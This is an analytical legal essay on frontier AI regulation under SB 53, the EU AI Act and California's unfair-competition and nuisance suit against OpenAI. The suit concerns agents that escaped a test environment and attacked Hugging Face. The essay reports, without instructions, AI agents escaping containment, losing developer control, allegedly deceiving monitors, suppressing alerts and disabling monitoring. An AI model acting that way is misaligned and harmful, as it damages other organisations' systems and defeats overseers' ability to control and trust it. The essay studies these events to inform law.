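Existing rules already tend to use a model's capabilities to judge its risk. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies models by their high-impact capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards based on their assessment results. For most systemic risks, the EU code calls for measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. Companies must also allow a safety margin, partly because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do.

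Murray and colleagues object that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. A capability rule will sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a model that no criminal would have used, and it will miss a weaker model that thousands of criminals do use. These errors seem acceptable if the rule creates a duty whose breach an official can prove. But someone still has to judge probability and acceptability when deciding which capabilities trigger which safeguards. That judgement now comes before release, and under both SB 53 and the EU code the developer largely makes it.

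## California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's models had carried out. To win, the state may have to prove what OpenAI knew, whether its precautions were good enough, and how dangerous its testing still is. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, and the two laws listed on the front page of the state's complaint are much older than AI.

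### The attack and the suit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a research environment that should have been closed. Agents running on those models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number of agents at 700. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it unprecedented.

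Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, but the company and the state disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it, whether it misled the public about its precautions, and whether it has since been open with investigators. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", which means that he believes them but can't vouch for them first-hand.

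Defendants in California normally have thirty days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal defence was not yet due in early December. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter the allegation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has found this to be true.

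### Why SB 53 probably did not require a report

SB 53 gives a developer fifteen days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is physically injured as a result.
2. One of the catastrophic risks defined in the law comes about and does harm.
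3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or physically injures someone.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries, which rules out SB 53's clauses on model weights and loss of control. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, but under SB 53 each of those episodes would count as a loss of control only if it hurt someone.

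The catastrophic-risk clause covers this type of event, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the reported harm to Hugging Face was far below the statute's threshold of more than fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause is the best argument for a duty to report, because it doesn't require an injury. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But a model can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone. This clause wouldn't require a report either unless the state had evidence that agents misled OpenAI's monitors in this incident and could also make its case about what "materially increased" means.

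The legislature could have made the attack clearly reportable by leaving "causing death or bodily injury" out of the clause on loss of control. OpenAI would then have had to report the attack within fifteen days of learning of it, and probably many of the other episodes too. Some reports would have covered trivial events, and a small office would have had to read them all. But the state would have automatically received much of the information it later tried to get by subpoena.

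The EU's reporting duty covers more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents under the Act include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to make an initial report. An attack on another company's servers by several hundred agents seems to qualify.

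It is less clear that the EU duty applies to models OpenAI hadn't released. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that it was only running an experiment. The Commission could reply that an attack on a real company counts as testing in real world conditions, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind. California's law does cover unreleased models, but it usually requires an injury, which the EU's does not.

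### Unfair competition and public nuisance

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the core of the state's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law is broad by design. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) quotes a description of it as targeting "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms" of misconduct as well as familiar frauds.

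The state needs to prove only that a practice was fraudulent, unfair or unlawful, not all three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone and no particular person was deceived. Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, and others require it to go against a policy set out in a statute. A practice is unlawful if it breaks any other law, so the state can base its claim on a duty in almost any statute.

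The state could borrow SB 53 in this way. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's duties to follow a safety framework and to tell the truth about risk. It is unclear whether the state pleads a breach of SB 53. The complaint's front page cites only section 17200 and the nuisance law, but a section 17200 claim can include breaches of statutes that the front page doesn't list. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of "unlawful" practices, but that word comes from section 17200 and needn't refer to SB 53.

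OpenAI might also cite SB 53 as a defence. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. OpenAI could argue that the legislature considered losses of control and decided that harmless ones need no official response. This argument seems weak because the same decision distinguishes permitting an act from merely failing to prohibit it, and a law that excuses a company from filing a report hardly permits it to run a badly contained test.

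The second law, section 3494 of the Civil Code, dates from 1872 and lets authorised officials "abate", or end, a public nuisance. A nuisance is roughly anything that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of their lives or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Polluted water is a typical example. In June, the Florida Attorney General also made a public nuisance claim against OpenAI, in a suit over ChatGPT.

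California courts have already applied nuisance law well beyond pollution. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The remedy was a fund to remove the paint. Bonta's suit differs because the nuisance he describes consists largely of attacks that haven't happened yet, whereas the lead paint was already on people's walls.

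The table sets out the main elements. Its last column separates what OpenAI has stated publicly from what it will probably argue.

| What the state must prove | What the state alleges | Evidence that could prove it | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice: statements likely to deceive the public | OpenAI gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight, but its oversight had serious gaps | The published statements; monitoring logs from the weeks before the attack | Likely: the statements described real safeguards and didn't promise perfection |
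| Unlawful practice: a breach of another law | Agents entered other organisations' systems without permission | Server logs, and proof of any mental element in the law the state borrows | Likely: nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to do this |
| Unfair practice: harm that outweighs usefulness, or an offence against a statutory policy | OpenAI removed safeguards and tested in an environment it had reason to distrust | Test plans; the cost of better containment; other developers' practice | Stated: every major AI lab has identified the same challenge |
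| Public nuisance: substantial, unreasonable interference affecting many people | Any system connected to the internet could be at risk | Records of every loss of control; expert evidence on likely damage | Likely: intrusions into particular organisations don't harm the public at large |
| Responsibility for the nuisance | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous and "ignored or missed" warning signs | Alerts, incident records and messages to managers | Likely: the agents exploited a flaw nobody had known about |
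| Need for a court order | The danger continues | Current test procedures; incidents since the summer | Stated: OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards |

### Intent, knowledge and risk in one case

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Neither law requires him to prove intent to harm, the hardest mental element to prove, although a law borrowed through the "unlawful" limb might. Proof of knowledge would still help the state with almost every row of the table, as it did against the paint companies.

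Some of that knowledge should be easy to prove. The state says OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. If so, OpenAI knew roughly what the models could do and that their usual safeguards were missing. It is harder to prove that OpenAI also knew the test environment might not contain the models.

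The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of an escape in the weeks before the attack, which combines two different accusations. The state could argue that the company was reckless if an engineer read an alert, understood it and let the test continue, because she would have had actual knowledge. If nobody opened the alert, the state can show only that OpenAI should have known, which is closer to negligence. The state probably can't yet tell which happened, because the answer is in OpenAI's internal records.

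OpenAI's best argument that it didn't know what its agents were doing could strengthen the deception claim against it. According to the complaint, the company says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That lack of knowledge would make it harder for OpenAI to defend any assurance that it was watching its agents constantly. A court will need the exact wording of those assurances, because "robust monitoring" promises less than constant oversight.

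OpenAI may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Boone reports that, according to the company, its AI used a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. This argument is weak because the complaint describes the models as able to find "novel vulnerabilities", and a developer testing such a model should expect it to find one, even if nobody can predict which. California's AB 316 might also stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. But the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and it may not apply here because the plaintiff is the state's people as a whole.

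Risk is harder for the state to prove. The harm to Hugging Face has already happened, but the nuisance claim also depends on future danger. The state fears that agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state can't show that a blackout is likely just by showing that agents broke into a website for AI researchers.

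The 80 losses of control are better evidence of danger than most regulators get, but the court would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious the failures were. Eighty failures would be a rate of 0.8 percent in 10,000 comparable tests, but 0.0008 percent in 10 million. An agent opening a web page it shouldn't have is much less serious than one taking over a hospital's computers. The complaint mentions some serious cases, including attacks on foreign government databases of health information and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

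The state may not need to estimate the chance of a blackout if it can show that cheap, ordinary monitoring would have detected the two-and-a-half-day attack on its first morning.

### The fight over evidence

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued about seven weeks later, still complaining that OpenAI had refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

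If this account is right, the state lacks the evidence it most needs. A letter from OpenAI to an affected organisation may show what the agents did, but is unlikely to show whether a manager had read an alert two weeks earlier. Internal messages could show that, and a lawsuit gives the state stronger means of getting them. The state's lawyers can question employees under oath, demand documents and ask the judge to penalise a refusal. OpenAI can still object that a request is too broad or that attorney-client privilege protects a document.

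The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor disputed the number in its published replies. If OpenAI gave investigators that number, the state can probably use it at trial, since courts generally admit a party's own statements against it. OpenAI could still dispute what "lost control" meant.

OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. In a statement quoted by Smalley, it says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a company can publish hundreds of pages about an accident and still withhold emails in which staff discussed the danger beforehand. Publication helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but OpenAI decides what goes into its own report,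 and a report can't be cross-examined in court.

OpenAI's safety improvements may not help the state much either. Holtzclaw reports that in August the company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring. California's evidence rules bar a claimant from using later precautions to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, because companies would otherwise hesitate to fix problems. OpenAI can also cite the improvements to argue that there is no continuing nuisance to abate. The state can respond by citing OpenAI's disclosure in early October, mentioned by Boone, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

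OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google partly support his claim about the industry, since all three have confirmed intrusions by their own models during tests. But it is a weak legal defence, because similar conduct by other labs would not by itself excuse OpenAI's. If the labs had identified the problem before July, the claim could also help the state prove that the attack was foreseeable. It would help OpenAI more in arguing that it acted reasonably, because a court may compare its precautions with those of its competitors.

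Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups brought a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack alongside other incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. To show that the companies know the danger, it quotes their own warnings, such as a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such general warnings show that executives take the risk seriously, but not that anyone knew a particular test was badly contained. Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that they lost money or property themselves, because the law requires this of private claimants.

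### What broad laws gain and lose

The older laws let California act against conduct that SB 53 mostly does not cover. They have no compute threshold or minimum number of casualties, and they apply to tests as well as products. The state can also seek more than a fine, and it is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bonta sued only four months after the attack, and a legislature would have struggled to define the problem in that time.

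The drawback is that nobody could have looked up in June 2026 what these laws required of an AI test. An engineer can't work out from "unfair" and "unreasonable" how often to check the logs. Nuisance law is especially unpredictable when courts apply it to a new field. California's courts made paint companies pay, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court in 2021 threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law didn't extend to making and selling a lawful product. The penalty is also hard to predict, because the $2,500 maximum applies to each violation and a court could count violations by statement, by incident or by person affected.

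This uncertainty is easier to defend for some claims than others. Any developer should know that it mustn't mislead the public about its safeguards, so OpenAI would have little reason to be surprised if the state proves deception. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, and developers have much less warning of what nuisance law requires. A careful company might spend heavily on containment, and a judge could still rule years later that it hadn't spent enough.

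A court order could reduce the uncertainty, but it would be hard to write and enforce. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would leave the parties disagreeing about what is adequate, and a detailed one could be out of date within months. The judge would probably need an expert to check compliance. If the case ends in a settlement, other developers will learn what OpenAI agreed to do, but they still won't know what the law required of it in July.

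## Rules or standards

A legislature could write a rule that tells AI developers how often to check their logs, but it would have to put a number in the statute, and it might pick the wrong one. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as "reasonable care", a court or an official decides this afterwards, when judging what a company did.

Most duties fall somewhere between the two. For example, a statute could express a developer's duty to contain a model during a hacking test in any of these ways:

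1. A developer must test its models safely.
2. A developer must take reasonable care to keep a model under test away from other people's systems.
3. A developer must test a model's hacking ability only in an isolated environment, and must monitor that environment throughout.
4. A developer must disconnect every machine in the test from the internet, have someone outside the test team try every outgoing route in the 24 hours before it starts, and have a person read the alerts at least once an hour.

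A judge applying version 1 has to decide nearly everything, including what "safely" means. In version 4, the legislature has made those decisions, and the judge checks network settings and timestamps. The open connection in Anthropic's tests would have breached version 4 as soon as a test began, whether or not anyone knew about it. But version 4 forbids a test that needs the internet for a good reason, and it doesn't cover a model that persuades a tester to carry its code out on a memory stick.

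### How often the question comes up

The best-known economic account of this choice is *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard. Kaplow argued that lawmakers who write a rule do most of the work of deciding what the law requires once, in advance, while a standard leaves companies and courts to do that work whenever the question comes up. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the cheaper choice depends on how often people have to apply the law.

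Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million per application, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million per application. After *n* applications, the totals in millions of dollars are:

- rule: 10 + 0.1*n*
- standard: 1 + *n*

The rule and the standard cost the same after ten applications. After five, the standard is cheaper, at $6 million against $10.5 million. After a hundred, the rule has cost $20 million and the standard $101 million.

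AI rules go out of date quickly, and rewriting them makes them more expensive. If an agency has to write the rule from scratch every year for five years, it spends $50 million on drafting, and the rule becomes cheaper than a standard only after about 54 applications, or eleven a year. If each later version costs only $2 million, the rule becomes cheaper after about 19 applications, or four a year.

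SB 53's main duties apply to only five to eight companies, which seems to favour standards. If eight companies were each investigated once a year, a standard would cost $41 million over five years, while the rule, rewritten each year, would cost $54 million.

But Kaplow also counted the occasions when people have to work out the law for themselves before acting. If eight developers each ran 100 hacking tests a year, they would have to make 4,000 decisions in five years about how to contain a model. No company would spend $1 million on advice about a routine test. But even at $20,000 a decision, the standard would cost $81 million, compared with $58 million for a yearly rule that costs $2,000 to apply each time. So a rule can be cheaper for something developers do every week, even if there are few developers. A standard suits rarer decisions, such as whether to release a model with an ability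 nobody has seen before.

These sums leave out the harm the law is meant to prevent. A few million dollars spent on drafting matters little next to a billion-dollar disaster, so a legislature should care more about whether a rule or a standard makes companies behave better. Kaplow also considered how people behave when they don't know what a standard requires. They can pay for advice or guess, and those who guess may take too little care or too much. Frontier developers can easily afford the advice, but their lawyers have almost no decided cases to base it on.

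### The errors a rule builds in

The law professor Colin Diver proposed three measures of a good rule in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). A rule is transparent if everyone concerned understands its words the same way. It is accessible if they can apply it to a real situation without much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results the rulemaker wanted.

Diver used the retirement of airline pilots as an example. A ban on flying after age 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets unfit ones of 50 keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident fits its purpose well, but pilots can't tell in advance whom it covers. A long table of disqualifying combinations of age, eyesight, blood pressure and experience might be both clear and accurate, but hardly anyone could use it.

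A rule is over-inclusive when it grounds a healthy pilot and under-inclusive when it lets an unfit one fly. Kaplow pointed out that these errors come from a rule's simplicity, not from lawmakers fixing its content in advance. Diver's long table is also a rule, but it would avoid most of these errors.

### SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations

SB 53's compute threshold does well on transparency because engineers broadly agree on what an operation is. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold after another 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The statute doesn't mention the computing that an older model uses to write training data for a new one, so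 lawyers could still argue about some totals.

A developer can check its own logs to see whether a model meets the threshold, but outsiders mostly have to estimate. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by a writer whom Anthropic told, after the writer had published a piece, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

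Four days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a much lower figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and added that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic counted operations in much the same way as the statute does. Kaplan's claim doesn't cover every model, and a reply to backslashN's post suggests that Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ operations, so Sacks may have been right about the very largest models.

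The disclosure shows that the threshold does badly on congruence. California's legislators chose it assuming that the most capable models generally take the most computing to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its bill analysis that AI progress "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning using more resources in training. There were already signs that this was changing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because work done after the initial training had become a better use of resources. Kaplan now attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

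### Which duties depend on the model

The effect of a model's low compute total depends on whether a duty covers the company or the model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the compute threshold, and a "large" frontier developer if it also passes the $500 million revenue test. But most of its duties cover only the models above that threshold.

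| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ only |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ only |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ only |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ only |
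| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ only |
| Avoid retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | All general-purpose models |

If Anthropic has trained at least one model above SB 53's compute threshold, it needs a safety framework, but the law doesn't require that framework to cover most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, or require release reports for them. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, escaped its developer's control and killed someone, the law would only encourage the developer to report the incident. A safety employee who warned the Attorney General about the same model would have whistleblower protection, because that part of the law uses the broader term "foundation model". A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has none of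 these duties, however capable its models are.

The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But the models now below the threshold include frontier models from one of the largest developers, a different gap from the one the legislature anticipated. Legislators deliberately excluded models under the threshold, since the committee's analysis lists the exclusion among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

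The threshold may also have mattered in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on it alone had left the attack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He is poorly placed to know, since he also said in the report that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. SB 53's injury requirement probably excluded the attack anyway, but if McCandlish is right, removing that requirement wouldn't have been enough to make OpenAI report the attack.

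The simplest fix would be to have the model-level duties cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, as the employee protections already do. Developers would then have to publish reports on some harmless small models, but the report that every frontier developer must publish is short and lists things like the release date and intended uses.

### Updating the threshold

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions starts with a report due by 1 January 2027. Besides making the definitions easier for outsiders to verify, the department must aim for simple ones that cover frontier models and that a company can apply before training. These aims are close to Diver's three measures, and they conflict in similar ways. For example, a developer can plan how much computing it will use before training, but it learns what a model can do only by training it.

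The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill. Each update therefore needs a new statute, which makes the yearly rewriting in Kaplow's example slower and more expensive.

Lowering the computing threshold would be the easiest change to draft. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations since June, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish said this could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objects that a federal bill using that figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". California could largely avoid this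 by keeping its revenue test for the heavier duties. A lower threshold would also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already audit it, but it measures a company's size, not the danger of its models. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train a very capable model and earn nothing in its first year. SB 53's revenue test also determines which companies the state can fine, since the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a start-up, but companies would have a reason to label research as something else.

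Capability tests come closest to the law's purpose, but a fixed test score goes out of date as quickly as a compute figure. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93 percent. A legal threshold of 85 percent would have covered the frontier models in 2023 and a great many ordinary models two years later.

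Harder tests would help for a while, but the people who run them are struggling to keep up. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judged that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". The testing organisation METR has since warned that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). An agency with statutory power to update the tests could do so more easily than a legislature could.

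Perplexity, a newer candidate, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. He meant the limits to be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure.

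The main weakness of a perplexity threshold is that developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference between OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A threshold would have treated the two models as roughly equal. Scores also depend on which text a developer uses and how it divides that text into pieces, so they are hard to compare between companies. Kaplan adds that developers could easily game the measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

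Every measure has gaps, so a legislature has to decide which errors it would rather make. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which considers which uses of computing a limit on AI progress should cover. They would rather cover too much than too little, because companies will relabel their work to escape a narrow definition. That preference is right for SB 53, since an unnecessary report takes some staff time but a missing one could hide a serious danger. It would be harder to defend for a ban on release, which could keep a useful and harmless model off the market.

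The EU reduces both kinds of error by combining a rule with a standard. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. Judging individual models takes officials more work than applying the threshold alone, but they only have to do it for the exceptions.

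### Starting with principles

Writing good rules takes knowledge that may not exist yet. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that governments begin mostly with principles, which are broad standards such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers apply them, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' skills. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and regulators would replace more of the principles with rules as knowledge grew.

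This proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules;
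- frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about the law.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of these are wrong.

One objection to principles is that a weak regulator can't enforce them. A regulator that knows too little to specify a good containment test may also know too little to tell whether a developer's own test was adequate, and the developer will have better-paid experts to argue that it was. Schuett and colleagues themselves say that principles cost more to enforce. If the regulator never gets the new staff and expertise it needs, companies will in practice decide for themselves what "safe and secure" means.

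The assumption that judging is easier than drafting seems right for serious failures. An official who couldn't have designed OpenAI's monitoring could still see that an attack had continued for two and a half days without anyone stopping it. The assumption seems much less true of close cases, such as whether a model needed one more month of testing. A government with a weak regulator would do better to start with a few crude rules that its staff can enforce, and add broad principles mainly to deal with serious failures.

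Schuett and colleagues' proposal also requires someone with the power to turn principles into rules. Courts can do it slowly, as Holmes described, but they need cases, and in California the legislature would have to pass a bill each time. An agency that could issue regulations would be much quicker and could proceed one precaution at a time. After the break-ins of 2026, there is no good reason to leave developers to work out for themselves that they should check a test environment's internet connections before a test. An agency could make that check a rule now and leave the quality of monitoring to "reasonable care" until engineers know more about what works.

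### The tests of fitness

Whether a rule or a standard is better depends on which of the six tests for turning a moral norm into law is applied. A rule usually makes it easier for a company to know in advance what to do and for different officials to reach the same answer. It also costs less to enforce if the duty comes up often.

Whether an outsider can observe a breach does not depend much on how precise the requirement is. The 10²⁶ threshold is exact, but only the developer can tell whether a model exceeds it. "Reasonable care" is vague, yet anyone could observe some breaches of it, such as a model breaking into a stranger's servers because nobody had checked its internet connection.

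A legislature using the test about errors to compare a rule with a standard should count the models that the rule misses as well as the wrong verdicts that judges would reach under the standard. Officials could apply SB 53's compute threshold correctly and still miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. A compute threshold that nobody updates could soon do worse on this test than a vague definition such as "the most capable models", even though officials would sometimes disagree about which models those are.

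## Duties to follow and truthfully describe one's own safety plan

A legislature that can't write good rules for AI developers can make each developer write its own and then enforce them. This is management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts it with two more familiar approaches. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and lets the factory choose how to achieve it.

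A performance rule works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. A technology rule works best if firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier AI mostly fits that description, because no regulator can measure how much a release raises the chance of a catastrophe, and a safeguard prescribed by statute might be obsolete within months. But frontier developers resemble one another at any given time, so a regulator could still prescribe a few precautions that all of them need.

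### What planning rules have achieved

American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to find the points in their process where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and decide how often to check it and what to do if the limit isn't met. A plant might commit to heating sausages to a certain temperature, checking every batch and throwing out any that fall short. The department doesn't approve plans beforehand, but its inspectors can read them, examine the plant's records and take samples. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

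Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But the plants were describing their own behaviour, and some would have made the changes anyway.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a stronger design, comparing plants in fourteen states that had adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals with plants elsewhere. She found larger cuts in toxic releases where the rules applied. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. Even so, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving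 Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on this approach.

A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so it may carry out its pollution plan without any threat of a fine. Coglianese and Lazer think food safety is different because investigators struggle to trace an illness to a particular plant, which leaves plants with too little reason to plan well or follow their plans. The government therefore has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. AI developers are more like food plants, since delaying a release costs them money and most of the benefit goes to other people.

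### What SB 53 requires

Under the text published by AGORA, a large frontier developer in California must:

1. write a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from internal use;
2. publish the framework on its website, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security;
3. implement the framework and comply with it;
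4. review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
5. summarise, when it releases a frontier model, the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results;
6. avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework.

The statute sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, for example, but doesn't have to hire any.

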